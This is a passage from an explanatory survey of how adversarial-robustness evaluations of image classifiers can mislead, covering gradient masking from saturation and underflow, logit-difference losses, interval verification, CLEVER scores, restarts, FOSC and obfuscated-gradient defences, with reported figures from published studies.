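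Mahmood and colleagues worked through one such case by hand. For a swatch that ResNet-20 classified as a mark, the logits were 49.218 and −48.582. Their exponentials are about 2.4 × 10²¹ and 8.0 × 10⁻²². When the two are added, the smaller is lost in rounding, so the probability of "mark" is exactly 1. The probability of "blank" is the smaller number divided by the larger, which they say underflows to zero. Subtracting the label vector (1, 0) from the probabilities (1, 0) leaves (0, 0). A similar swatch with logits of 18.516 and −18.059 had a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for "blank" and a nonzero gradient.

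However, their own figures put the quotient in the first case at about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³. This is too small for a full-precision 32-bit number but some 240 times larger than the smallest subnormal, so a computer that follows the 32-bit standard in full would keep it. The gap between the logits, 97.8, also lies between the two underflow limits of 87 and 103. An exact zero therefore requires hardware or software that replaces subnormals with zero, or a coarser format somewhere in the calculation. Mahmood and colleagues mention one candidate, TensorFloat-32, which PyTorch uses for convolutions on NVIDIA hardware and which stores only 10 bits of a number's digits. It is unclear which of these happened. Keeping the subnormal might not have helped the attack either, since multiplying it by any factor below about 0.002 on the way back to the pixels would have turned it into zero.

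Mahmood and colleagues trained SimpleCNN and ResNet-20 with Adam and no weight decay, so no weight penalty limited the growth of the margins. These settings fit the analysis by Barron and colleagues.

To get around the problem, they replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits:

loss = z(wrong) − z(true)

The new loss comes from one by Croce and Hein, which also divides by a gap between logits. The new loss omits this division because it requires at least three classes. Its gradient at the logits is always 1 for the wrong class and −1 for the true one. This gradient involves no exponentials, so high confidence can't make it underflow or round to zero.

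They compared the losses using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The largest budget, 255/255, lets the attack give every pixel any value, so it is an unbounded attack and should break every image. The table gives robust accuracy for the three convolutional networks:

| Network and training data | Loss | Budget 8/255 | Budget 32/255 | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN, bubbles | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
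| | logit difference | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, with swatches | cross-entropy | 82.5% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| | logit difference | 82.4% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with swatches | cross-entropy | 100% | 2.0% | 45.3% |
| | logit difference | 100% | 2.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, bubbles | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | logit difference | 100% | 92.1% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with swatches | cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
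| | logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unbounded attack failed on a large share of images for all of these networks when it used cross-entropy, but succeeded on every image when it used the logit difference. Switching losses made the biggest difference for ResNet-20 trained with swatches, where the attack succeeded on every image even with perturbations limited to 4/255, which are too small to notice on a screen.

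The failures also match the zero-gradient counts. SimpleCNN had zero gradients for nearly all filled bubbles and no blank ones. Its accuracy under the unbounded cross-entropy attack was 50%, as it would be if the attack had broken every blank bubble and no filled one. For ResNet-20 trained with swatches, 179 of the 1,000 images had a zero gradient on the first step, and ordinary PGD left 16.6% of images unbroken at every budget. The two losses gave almost identical results for the linear classifier and for CaiT, a transformer, so the new loss didn't make every attack stronger.

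On ResNet-20 trained with bubbles only, however, FGSM with cross-entropy broke every image at the largest budget. If the gradient had been zero for all of those images, as the PGD test found, FGSM would have left them unchanged. Mahmood and colleagues note the exception but don't explain it.

Restoring the gradient didn't remove all the measured robustness. ResNet-20 trained on bubbles only still classified every image correctly at 8/255 and 92.1% at 32/255, while the version trained with swatches misclassified every image at 4/255. These figures are still upper bounds, but the attack now had a full-strength gradient at the logits. The network with the most zero gradients may therefore also have had a decision boundary farther from the images.

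## Can saturation make a network robust?

A vanishing gradient and a distant decision boundary can occur together, as they may have in the ResNet-20 trained on bubbles only, but neither implies the other, even in a single sigmoid unit. The gradient at an input describes how the output responds to very small changes, while robustness depends on how far the input can move before the label changes.

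### Raising the gain of one unit

Suppose a sigmoid unit has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and its weighted sum is h = 2. Its output is above 0.5 when h is positive and below 0.5 when h is negative, so it switches at h = 0. As in the linear models behind FGSM, moving every input by d in the harmful direction lowers h by d times the sum of the absolute weights. The max-norm distance to the switching point is therefore

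distance = |h| / Σ|w|

For this unit, the distance is 2 / 10 = 0.2.

A gain multiplies h and every weight by the same factor, so it cancels out of the distance. The slopes in this table are with respect to h:

| Gain | Output | Slope at the input | Slope at the switching point | Distance to the switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 | 0.2 |
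| 100 | 1 − 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 25 | 0.2 |

At a gain of 100, an attacker who has covered 95% of the distance to the switching point still sees an output of 0.99995. Almost all of the change happens in the last 5%, and just past that point the output is as flat as before, but near 0.

Trained networks can also be flat on the wrong side of a boundary. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) shows that a different kind of flatness, low curvature of the loss, implies local but not global robustness. It also reports that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

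In a network with several layers, changing the gain of the hidden units can move the decision boundary, because it also changes their outputs. Brendel and Bethge's experiment avoids this complication. They changed the gain only to compute the gradient and always attacked the original network, so the boundary stayed fixed. With gains below 0.001 the attack was highly successful. With larger gains, zeros appeared in the gradient, and the success rate fell as the zeros became more common. Brendel and Bethge also report that ordinary FGSM, which uses the plain gradient, succeeded on 62% of the few images whose gradient had at least one non-zero entry.

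### The geometric arguments of 2017

Nayebi and Ganguli didn't rest their case on failed attacks alone. To find out how the network's output changes between two digits, they moved in a straight line from the most confident image of one digit to the most confident image of another, for example from a 3 to a 7. At each point they calculated

dl = √(dxᵀ Jᵀ G J dx)

Here dx is a small step in the image and J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. The matrix G has entries p(i)(1 − p(i)) on its diagonal and −p(i)p(j) elsewhere. The result, dl, measures how far the class probabilities move. Along the line, dl varied smoothly in the ordinary network, but in the saturated network it was close to zero for long stretches, with sharp peaks where the predicted class changed.

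Changing the gain alone can produce this pattern. In the two-pixel classifier from earlier, if both pixels move in their harmful directions, dl per unit of movement is about 2.9 at the starting image and 3 at the decision boundary. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes these values to about 10⁻⁷ and 300, but the boundary is still 0.075 away. Nayebi and Ganguli expected the flat stretches to hinder gradient-based attackers, and they do, but the slope at the starting image doesn't determine the distance to the boundary.

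The point where the label changes on the line between two digits does give an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The bound is poor, because an adversarial example could lie much closer in another direction. At pixels where one image is black and the other white, the midpoint of the line differs from each image by 0.5, twice the budget of 0.25 used for FGSM.

They also used the singular values of J to count the directions in which a small step changes the logits a lot. Each large singular value corresponds to one such direction. At the transitions, several singular values became large in the ordinary network, but only one did in the saturated network. They argued that this leaves an attacker fewer directions to exploit.

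However, an attacker needs only one sensitive direction. The logistic regression model that Goodfellow and his co-authors trained to tell 3s from 7s has exactly one at every input, and FGSM still raised its error rate to 99%. Having few sensitive directions helps more against random noise, because a random change to a 784-pixel image typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction.

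The wide separation between digits in the hidden layers is a distance between hidden outputs, not between images, and saturation alone can increase it. Inferring a distance between images from it would also require a limit on how much a change in the pixels can alter the hidden outputs.

The argument about heavy-tailed weights does concern input distance. Its formula for the smallest successful perturbation is the distance formula above, with the correct class's lead as h and the differences between the two prototypes as the weights. A gain cancels out of this formula too. So this is their strongest argument in principle, although the effect seems smaller than they reported.

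For random vectors with 20,000 entries, the threshold depends almost entirely on averages, so we can calculate it directly. Scaled by the average size of the input's entries, it is about 1.11 for normally distributed weights and approaches 1.36 for the most heavy-tailed weights in the sampled family, an increase of 22%. The reported increase of almost 40% seems to be measured from 1 rather than from 1.11. Part of the 22% comes from the scaling, because heavy-tailed weights make the average entry smaller. The unscaled threshold, which matters for a fixed pixel budget, rises by only about 8%. The gain of up to 300% for weights drawn from the saturated network would also shrink without the scaling.

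### When a flat region protects the input

Saturation protects an input if every unit stays in the same flat range throughout the epsilon-ball. The units' outputs then barely change, whichever point in the ball the attacker chooses. For one layer, interval arithmetic can check this, because each unit's h stays within ε · Σ|w| of its value at the image.

Take an image with pixels u = 0.6 and v = 0.5 again, a budget of 0.1, and two sigmoid units:

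h₁ = 40u − 20v − 4
h₂ = −30u + 10v + 1

The two units' outputs, a₁ and a₂, determine class A's lead over class B, which is 3a₁ − 3a₂ − 1. At the image, h₁ = 10 and h₂ = −12. The first unit's absolute weights sum to 60, so h₁ stays between 4 and 16, and a₁ is at least 0.982. The second unit's absolute weights sum to 40, so h₂ stays between −16 and −8, and a₂ is at most about 0.0003. The lead is therefore between 1.94 and 2 everywhere in the ball, so no adversarial example exists there. This calculation uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it.

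If the first unit is instead h₁ = 200u − 100v − 60, h₁ is still 10 at the image, so the unit has the same output and the same slope with respect to h₁. But the absolute values of its weights now sum to 300, which reduces its distance to the switching point from 0.167 to 0.033. Its input h₁ now ranges from −20 to 40. At the corner (0.5, 0.6), h₁ is −20, the lead falls to about −1, and the label becomes B. Fontana limited the sum of a unit's positive weights for this reason.

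Brendel and Bethge's replicated sigmoid network must have failed such a check for nearly all of its test images. If every hidden unit had stayed deep in the same flat range throughout the ball, the reduced-gain attack could hardly have changed the network's output. Nobody appears to have run the check on the original networks.

With more layers, each layer's output range becomes the next layer's input range, and the intervals soon become too wide. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an input z between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs that compute z + 2 and −z + 2. Their sum is always 4, but interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent and returns a range from 3 to 5. A failed interval check therefore doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists.

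### Training ReLUs to keep their state

A ReLU is stable if it stays on or stays off throughout the ball. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, calls a ReLU stable inactive if the upper bound on h is at most 0, and stable active if the lower bound is at least 0. A stable inactive ReLU is flat, since it outputs 0 for every allowed input. Stability is broader than saturation because it also includes stable active ReLUs, which are linear and pass changes on in full. If all the ReLUs in a network are stable, the network is linear inside the ball, and its worst case is easy to calculate.

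Xiao and colleagues trained networks for this property so that a verifier could analyse them faster. A verifier has to consider both states of every unstable ReLU, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. For each ReLU with lower bound l and upper bound u, they added the penalty

−tanh(1 + u · l)

If both bounds on a ReLU's input have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is near −1. With bounds of −2 and 3, the penalty is close to +1. The 2017 saturation penalty, by contrast, is computed only on the training images. Raising a sigmoid unit's gain reduces the saturation penalty without moving the switching point. A higher gain can't make an unstable ReLU stable, because multiplying both bounds by a positive number doesn't change their signs.

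They tested the method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The verifier had 120 seconds per image to prove that no adversarial example existed or to find one. The table compares networks with and without the stability penalty:

| | MNIST, budget 0.1, without | MNIST, with | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255, without | CIFAR-10, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable ReLUs per image | 278 | 101 | 666 | 54 |
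| Accuracy on clean images | 98.94% | 98.68% | 50.69% | 40.45% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 95.12% | 95.13% | 31.28% | 26.78% |
| Images proved robust | 91.58% | 94.33% | 7.09% | 20.27% |
| Average solving time | 6.4 s | 0.5 s | 82.9 s | 22.3 s |

The penalty made robustness easier to prove, but there's little sign that it made the networks more robust. On MNIST, the verifier's proofs and adversarial examples put true robust accuracy between 91.58% and 94.45% without the penalty, and between 94.33% and 94.38% with it. On CIFAR-10, the range narrowed from 7.09–31.28% to 20.27–22.74%, so true robust accuracy may have fallen. Xiao and colleagues attribute the extra proofs on CIFAR-10 mainly to faster verification.

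All of these networks also had adversarial training, meant to make them robust, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. On MNIST, adding the weight penalty to adversarial training alone cut the number of unstable ReLUs from about 1,518 (measured on only 100 images) to 505. This fits the distance formula, because smaller weights narrow the range of h.

Verifiers can also use stability that a network already has. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a method that finds stable ReLUs without retraining the network. The method also looks for ReLUs that are stable in only part of the ball.

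### Estimating the distance from gradients

Even without a proof, one could try to estimate the distance from the gradients around an image, as CLEVER does. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, based this score on a theorem about the lead of the predicted class c over each other class j:

distance ≥ min over j of [z(c) − z(j)] / L(j)

L(j) is the largest gradient norm of that lead in a ball of radius R around the image. If the ratio of the lead to L(j) is greater than R, the theorem guarantees only R. When distance is measured in the max norm, the gradient norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the two-pixel classifier, the lead is 0.45 and its gradient is (4, −2) everywhere, so L(j) is 6 and the bound is 0.45 / 6 = 0.075, which is the exact distance.

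In a deep network the gradient varies across the ball, and finding its largest norm is usually too hard. CLEVER estimates it from random samples. Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 points, computed the gradient at each point and kept the largest norm from each batch. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to these maxima and used the fitted limit as L(j). *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library that includes CLEVER as a metric, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still lists it among the estimation methods.

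The theorem gives a true lower bound, but the score replaces L(j) with an estimate. Goodfellow objected in 2018 that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He described a network that first rounds each pixel up to the next of many closely spaced levels, so its output changes only in steps. The gradient is zero at almost every point, so CLEVER treats the network as constant, even if the layers after the rounding are easy to fool.

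CLEVER's theorem doesn't cover functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps and pointed out that random samples will miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. The ramps would have to be very narrow, because 512,000 samples of a 784-pixel image give about 400 million chances for a pixel to land on one.

A saturated unit can mislead the score in a much less contrived way. An example is the 100-input unit from the start of this section, with a gain of 100, its output minus 0.5 as the lead, and inputs sampled within a radius of 0.3. Random changes to the inputs mostly cancel, so h typically stays within about 0.17 of its starting value of 2. It would have to move more than eleven times as far to reach the switching point. Every sampled gradient would be practically zero, so CLEVER would return its maximum of 0.3, although the true distance is 0.2. The theorem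 with the correct L would give only 0.002, because the gradient norm at the switching point is 250. This failure doesn't depend on rounding, unlike the one Goodfellow described for saturated sigmoids. He also pointed out that CLEVER gives no warning when numerical errors distort its score.

In their original experiments, Weng and colleagues tested an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, which are flat at both ends because their output is capped. Carlini and Wagner's attack, targeting the least likely class, succeeded at an average L2 distance of 2.349, almost the same as the 2.377 for the ordinary network. But the average CLEVER score rose from 1.257 to 3.312. A lower bound can't be larger than a distance at which an attack has succeeded, so many of the bounded network's scores must have been too high. Weng and colleagues interpreted the higher scores as a sign that the defence worked.

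Saturation can't explain every overestimate. On a CIFAR-10 network with softplus units, which have no upper limit, the average score was 0.599 when the target was the second most likely class, but the attack succeeded at a distance of only 0.262. On Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the score exceeded the attack's L2 distance for up to 25% of images, though Weng and colleagues describe the differences as fairly small.

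Weng, Zhang and colleagues answered Goodfellow later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argued that CLEVER avoids saturation because it uses logits, and that its random samples are likely to escape small regions with misleading gradients. For layers such as the staircase, they ran the rounding as usual but skipped it when computing the gradient. They tested this on an ImageNet classifier by reducing the colour depth of its input images or compressing them. For a randomly chosen target class, the average score fell from 0.356 to 0.262 with reduced colour depth and to 0.278 with compression, so these two forms of masking no longer inflated it.

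The reply deals with the staircase but doesn't settle the case of saturated hidden units. Using logits removes the softmax from the gradient but not the slopes of the hidden units. The random samples in the 100-input example never come near the region that matters. The reply includes a network with tanh units, which can saturate, and its scores stayed well below the attack distances, but nobody had trained that network to saturate. Weng and colleagues also limit their claim to cases where backpropagation doesn't fail, and it can fail in a heavily saturated network.

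CLEVER cannot simply use the reduced-gain gradient either, because the theorem behind the score applies only to the gradients of the original network. An attacker who uses the substitute gradient can test the resulting input on the original network, but there is no similar way to check a CLEVER score computed from that gradient.

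## What does running the attack for longer add?

The simplest response to a failed attack is to run it for longer, with either more iterations from the same starting point or more restarts. More iterations help if the attack was still making progress when it stopped, and restarts help if it got stuck somewhere that depended on its starting point. Neither helps if the gradient is useless throughout the epsilon-ball.

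### Step size and number of steps

PGD moves each pixel by at most α per step, so a pixel can travel at most n · α in n steps. Mądry and colleagues attacked MNIST networks with 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. A pixel can move 0.4 in those steps, which is enough to get from its original value to either edge of its allowed range. But a random start may put the pixel near the edge opposite the one it needs to reach, and crossing the whole range takes 60 steps.

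In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) saw the same limit when they used PGD to generate training examples. Each step was a sixth of the budget, so 12 steps could cross the ball. Training with many more steps than that made the networks at most marginally more robust.

Larger steps cross the ball faster, but PGD's steps don't shrink near a maximum. With a fixed α, the attack can therefore jump back and forth across a narrow peak indefinitely, and using a smaller α corrects this.

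Each step of plain PGD depends only on the current point, so if one step returns the point it started from, every later step will too. This happens where the computed gradient is zero, and in a corner of the box where the gradient pushes every pixel against its limit. The corner may be the true maximum, a poor local maximum, or an artefact. In the two-pixel classifier with its logits multiplied by 100, for example, PGD stopped at (0.6, 0.6) because rounding had removed the true class's entry from the gradient.

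Restarts can make that last attack succeed. If brightening the second pixel brings A's lead below 16.6, the missing entry returns and PGD succeeds. This happens whenever the first pixel starts below about 0.58, as it does in about 40% of random starts in the box. Multiplying the logits further makes restarts less useful. In the limit, a start succeeds only if it is already misclassified, which is true of 3.5% of the box, so PGD amounts to random sampling. With 784 pixels instead of two, that share could be vanishingly small.

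### How far Adam can move a pixel

The 30-million-iteration run used Adam, whose steps do depend on the size of the gradient once it falls below the constant 10⁻⁸. Nayebi and Ganguli didn't report the learning rate, so nobody can reconstruct the actual step sizes. The table assumes a common choice, α = 0.001, and a gradient that stays constant:

| Gradient entry | Movement per step | Movement in 30 million steps |
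|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | crosses the full pixel range in 2,000 steps |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁷ | crosses the full pixel range in 10 million steps |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹³ | 0.000003 |

One grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so the last two rows describe images that look unchanged.

These figures assume exact arithmetic. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, and adding less than half that gap to one of them leaves it unchanged. A pixel at 0.6 with a gradient of 10⁻¹⁸ therefore stays at exactly 0.6 for all 30 million steps. A black pixel can move at first, because the numbers near zero are closer together, but it stalls at about 2 × 10⁻⁶. At this learning rate, a pixel above 0.5 needs a gradient of at least about 3 × 10⁻¹³ to move.

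The image in the 2017 run changed, so unless the learning rate was enormous, some of its gradient entries must have been far larger than 10⁻¹⁸. But rounding errors alone can also change pixels. If these errors give a pixel's gradient a random sign at every step and are well above 10⁻⁸ in size, Adam typically moves the pixel about 0.001 · √n from its starting value in n steps. A million such steps could take it from black to white.

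The mean distance from the starting image eventually levelled off, though Nayebi and Ganguli don't report when. Adam may have reached a local optimum, or the gradient may have shrunk as more units saturated. The image could also have kept changing while staying at a constant distance from the start. If it had stopped changing, the remaining iterations all tested the same image.

### Logit pairing

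In some well-documented cases, more iterations overturned a claim of robustness. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a training penalty that pulls the logits for an image and its adversarial version together. The paper claimed the best accuracy under attack at the time. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the claimed accuracy was 27.9% under a targeted attack with a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

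Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the released code and network with 100 PGD steps instead of the default 20, and this change alone reduced accuracy significantly. Their own PGD attack, run for up to 1,000 steps or until it converged, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong label for 98.6% of images. The loss surface around the images was bumpier than for an ordinary network, so the attack needed more steps, but it reached nearly the same result.

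The drop from 27.9% to 0.6% may partly reflect a difference between networks, because the defence's creators told Engstrom and colleagues that the published 27.9% came from different, unreleased networks. The comparison between 20 and 100 steps avoids this problem, since both runs attacked the released network.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied the whole family of methods. It includes clean logit pairing, which pulls together the logits of pairs of unmodified images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. They first searched over step sizes and numbers of steps, then added restarts. These are their accuracies for 1,000 MNIST images at a budget of 0.3:

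| Training | 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 200 steps of about 0.2, one start | 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training and adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

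For logit squeezing, the better settings lowered accuracy under attack by about 32 percentage points, and the restarts lowered it by another 34. Its apparent robustness came partly from unfinished searches and partly from poor local maxima. More computation also reversed the ranking of the last two rows. With one start, adding logit pairing to adversarial training seemed to help slightly, but with 10,000 starts the combination did worse than adversarial training alone.

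Adversarial logit pairing without adversarial training kept most of its accuracy on MNIST. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether its small lead there was real or came from a distorted loss surface. On Tiny ImageNet, the accuracy of a network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

In 2024, Li, Liang and colleagues described logit pairing as an abandoned approach in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. They found a similar problem in TRADES, a widely used training method that also penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. One network trained on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, kept 28.7% accuracy on validation images under 10-step PGD but only 10.4% on test images under AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled. For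 another network, trained with the same settings but a different random seed, accuracy fell only from 24.4% to 20.3%.

### Where accuracy levels off

More computation had less effect on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. With one start, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps and 91.8% after 100. With 20 starts, it was 90.4% after 40 steps and 89.3% after 100. The strongest of these attacks computed 50 times as many gradients as the weakest and lowered accuracy by a further 3.9 points.

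Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images until the loss levelled off. The final points lay far apart, but for each image their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, but acknowledged that isolated ones could exist.

Clustered losses across restarts are good evidence that restarting the same attack won't change the result much. They are weaker evidence of robustness, because an attack that always fails in the same way also produces them. For example, if every start has zero gradient and zero loss, the final losses are all zero.

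### What N failed restarts support

Suppose a random restart has probability p of finding an adversarial example for a given image. The probability that N independent restarts all fail is (1 − p)^N. At 95% confidence, we can rule out any p for which this is less than 0.05, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3 / N

for large N. Ten thousand failures put p below 0.03%. Twenty failures only put it below 14%, and a single failure leaves everything up to 95% open. The 30-million-iteration run had one starting point, and it wasn't a random one. However long the run lasted, it counts at most as N = 1.

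Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 restarts for individual images under clean logit pairing. For some images, the attack reached a high loss only from a good starting point. If one start in a thousand works, 20 restarts have a 2% chance of including one that does, while 10,000 restarts almost certainly will.

The bound applies to the success rate of one attack with one way of choosing starting points, not to the probability that an adversarial example exists. For the 100-input sigmoid unit that misled CLEVER, at a gain of 100, a budget of 0.3 certainly allows an adversarial example. But far fewer than one random start in a million gets close enough to the switching point for 32-bit arithmetic to return a nonzero slope. A million restarts would almost certainly all fail, and we would correctly conclude that p is below 0.0003% even though the network is easy to fool.

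### A vanished gradient looks like convergence

Instead of counting steps, one can measure whether an attack has finished. Wang and colleagues proposed the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC) for this. For a current image x′ in the epsilon-ball around the original image x₀, it is

c(x′) = max over x in the ball of ⟨x − x′, ∇L(x′, y)⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the loss kept its current slope everywhere, c would be the largest further increase available within the budget. For the max norm this becomes

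c(x′) = ε · ‖∇L‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x₀, ∇L⟩

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. In the original two-pixel classifier, c is 0.1 · (1.56 + 0.78) = 0.234 at the starting image. At the adversarial corner it is 0, because both pixels have already moved by the full budget in the direction of the gradient.

Wang and colleagues tested the measure on a CIFAR-10 network by sorting PGD's results into 20 groups by value of c. The groups with lower values had higher losses and lower accuracy, so they interpreted a value closer to 0 as a sign of a stronger attack. But they also state that c is 0 whenever the gradient is 0. With the logits multiplied by 100, the exact value at the starting image is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, so by this measure the attack looks almost perfectly converged before it has taken a step. At (0.6, 0.6), where rounding causes PGD to go wrong, the value computed from the 32-bit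 gradient is exactly 0.

Dividing c by ε · ‖∇L‖₁ removes the dependence on the gradient's size. The ratio is 1 at the starting image, whatever the gain, and 0 at the adversarial corner. It is undefined when the gradient is exactly zero, which makes the problem visible. But it is still 0 at (0.6, 0.6) because it uses the same misleading gradient.

Li and colleagues use FOSC in the opposite way, treating a high value as a sign of gradient masking. That makes sense for their TRADES networks, where a jagged loss surface keeps PGD from converging. In a saturated network, the same rule would rate the most heavily masked gradients as the least masked.

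Recent work still uses FOSC both to measure attack strength and to detect gradient masking. *DAC-LoRA* (2025), a method for adapting a trained model with few examples, treats a lower value as a sign of a stronger attack when it schedules adversarial training. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) includes FOSC in a quick screening for gradient masking before the more compute-intensive attacks. It reports that the screening was right for about 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the screening missed, and a saturated network with near-zero gradients is likely to be among them. There appears to be no recent study of how many iterations or restarts an evaluation needs.

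### Converged attacks that were still wrong

In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) compared long runs of standard attacks with a method that doesn't use gradient descent on a loss. The network is linear within any region where no ReLU switches on or off, so finding the smallest change that alters the label within that region is a convex problem, which has no poor local optima. Their attack starts from training images of other classes, moves towards the image under attack as far as it can while the network still gives the wrong label, and solves this problem in many nearby regions.

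They measured accuracy on 500 MNIST images with a budget of 2.0 in the L2 norm:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarial training, L2 norm | Adversarial training, max norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 10.6% | 69.8% | 81.2% |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 2.8% | 67.2% | 53.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 10,000 iterations | 0.6% | 70.6% | 65.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 0.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
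| Linear-region attack | 0.2% | 68.0% | 3.2% |

Carlini and Wagner's attack had practically converged on both adversarially trained networks, since ten times as many iterations changed its results by less than one point. The plateaus themselves don't show how close those results were to the best attack's. They were within four points on the network trained for the L2 norm and 61 points too high on the network trained for the max norm.

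Mądry and colleagues trained the max-norm network against a different kind of change, so the 3.2% doesn't contradict their max-norm result of 89.3%. The new attack wasn't always the strongest. PGD with 10,000 starts did slightly better on the L2-trained network, and Carlini and Wagner's attack did slightly better on average on CIFAR-10.

The linear-region attack was also the slowest, taking 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 55 hours for 100,000 iterations of Carlini and Wagner's attack and 18 hours for PGD with 10,000 starts at a single budget. But extra time alone is unlikely to explain its advantage on the max-norm network, because 90,000 additional iterations improved Carlini and Wagner's attack by only 0.8 points there.

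## Which signs show that the optimiser failed?

The loss can plateau because the network is robust or because the attack failed, so researchers also look for results that a working attack could not produce. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists five. One is that an unbounded attack fails on some images, as happened in the ballot experiments. The other four come from comparing the attack with a weaker attack or a smaller budget.

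### Results that a working attack could not produce

If FGSM breaks more images than PGD, something is wrong with PGD, because an iterative attacker can do everything a one-step attacker can. Athalye and his co-authors think the iterative attack has probably got stuck at a local optimum. The ResNet-20 trained on bubbles showed this sign only at the largest budget.

A black-box attack should not do better than a white-box attack, because a white-box attacker could run the same attack. The white-box attacker has the network's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and either queries the network for its outputs or builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and hopes that they transfer. Random sampling should not do better either. If a gradient attack fails on an image, 100,000 random points from the epsilon-ball should not include an adversarial example.

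A larger perturbation budget should raise the attack's success rate, because every input allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 32/255. For the ResNet-20 trained with swatches, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack instead rose from 30.4% at 8/255 to 64.7% at 32/255. The attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 34% of the images at the larger budget.

Saturation doesn't produce all of these signs. The 100-input sigmoid unit with a gain of 100 switches at a distance of 0.2, but its computed slope at the starting input is exactly zero. FGSM and PGD both fail from there, so comparing them doesn't expose the problem. Random sampling at a budget of 0.3 would almost certainly fail too. But PGD still fails when the budget is raised to 0.5, which is suspicious, and a transfer attack works. An attacker who builds the adversarial example on a copy of the unit with a gain of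 1 finds the right direction, because the direction doesn't depend on the gain.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied this reasoning to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against white-box attackers, but none had a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Some of these seven used operations without a derivative or caused numerical instability, some added randomness at test time, and some ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

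The table shows the defences for which the paper gives both the original claim and a new measurement:

| Defence | What it does to the image | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel into a row of binary digits | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | the same | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | compresses it or rebuilds it from patches, for example | over 60% | 0% |
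| Random resizing and padding | changes its size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | replaces it with a more probable image nearby | 46% | 9% |

Three more defences relied on obfuscated gradients. One that switches off units at random fell to 0% accuracy, and a method for detecting adversarial examples fell to 5%. Defense-GAN kept 55%, so the attack circumvented it only partly. The new attacks did not weaken the claims of the two remaining defences, which both used forms of adversarial training. One of these, the method of Mądry and colleagues, had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

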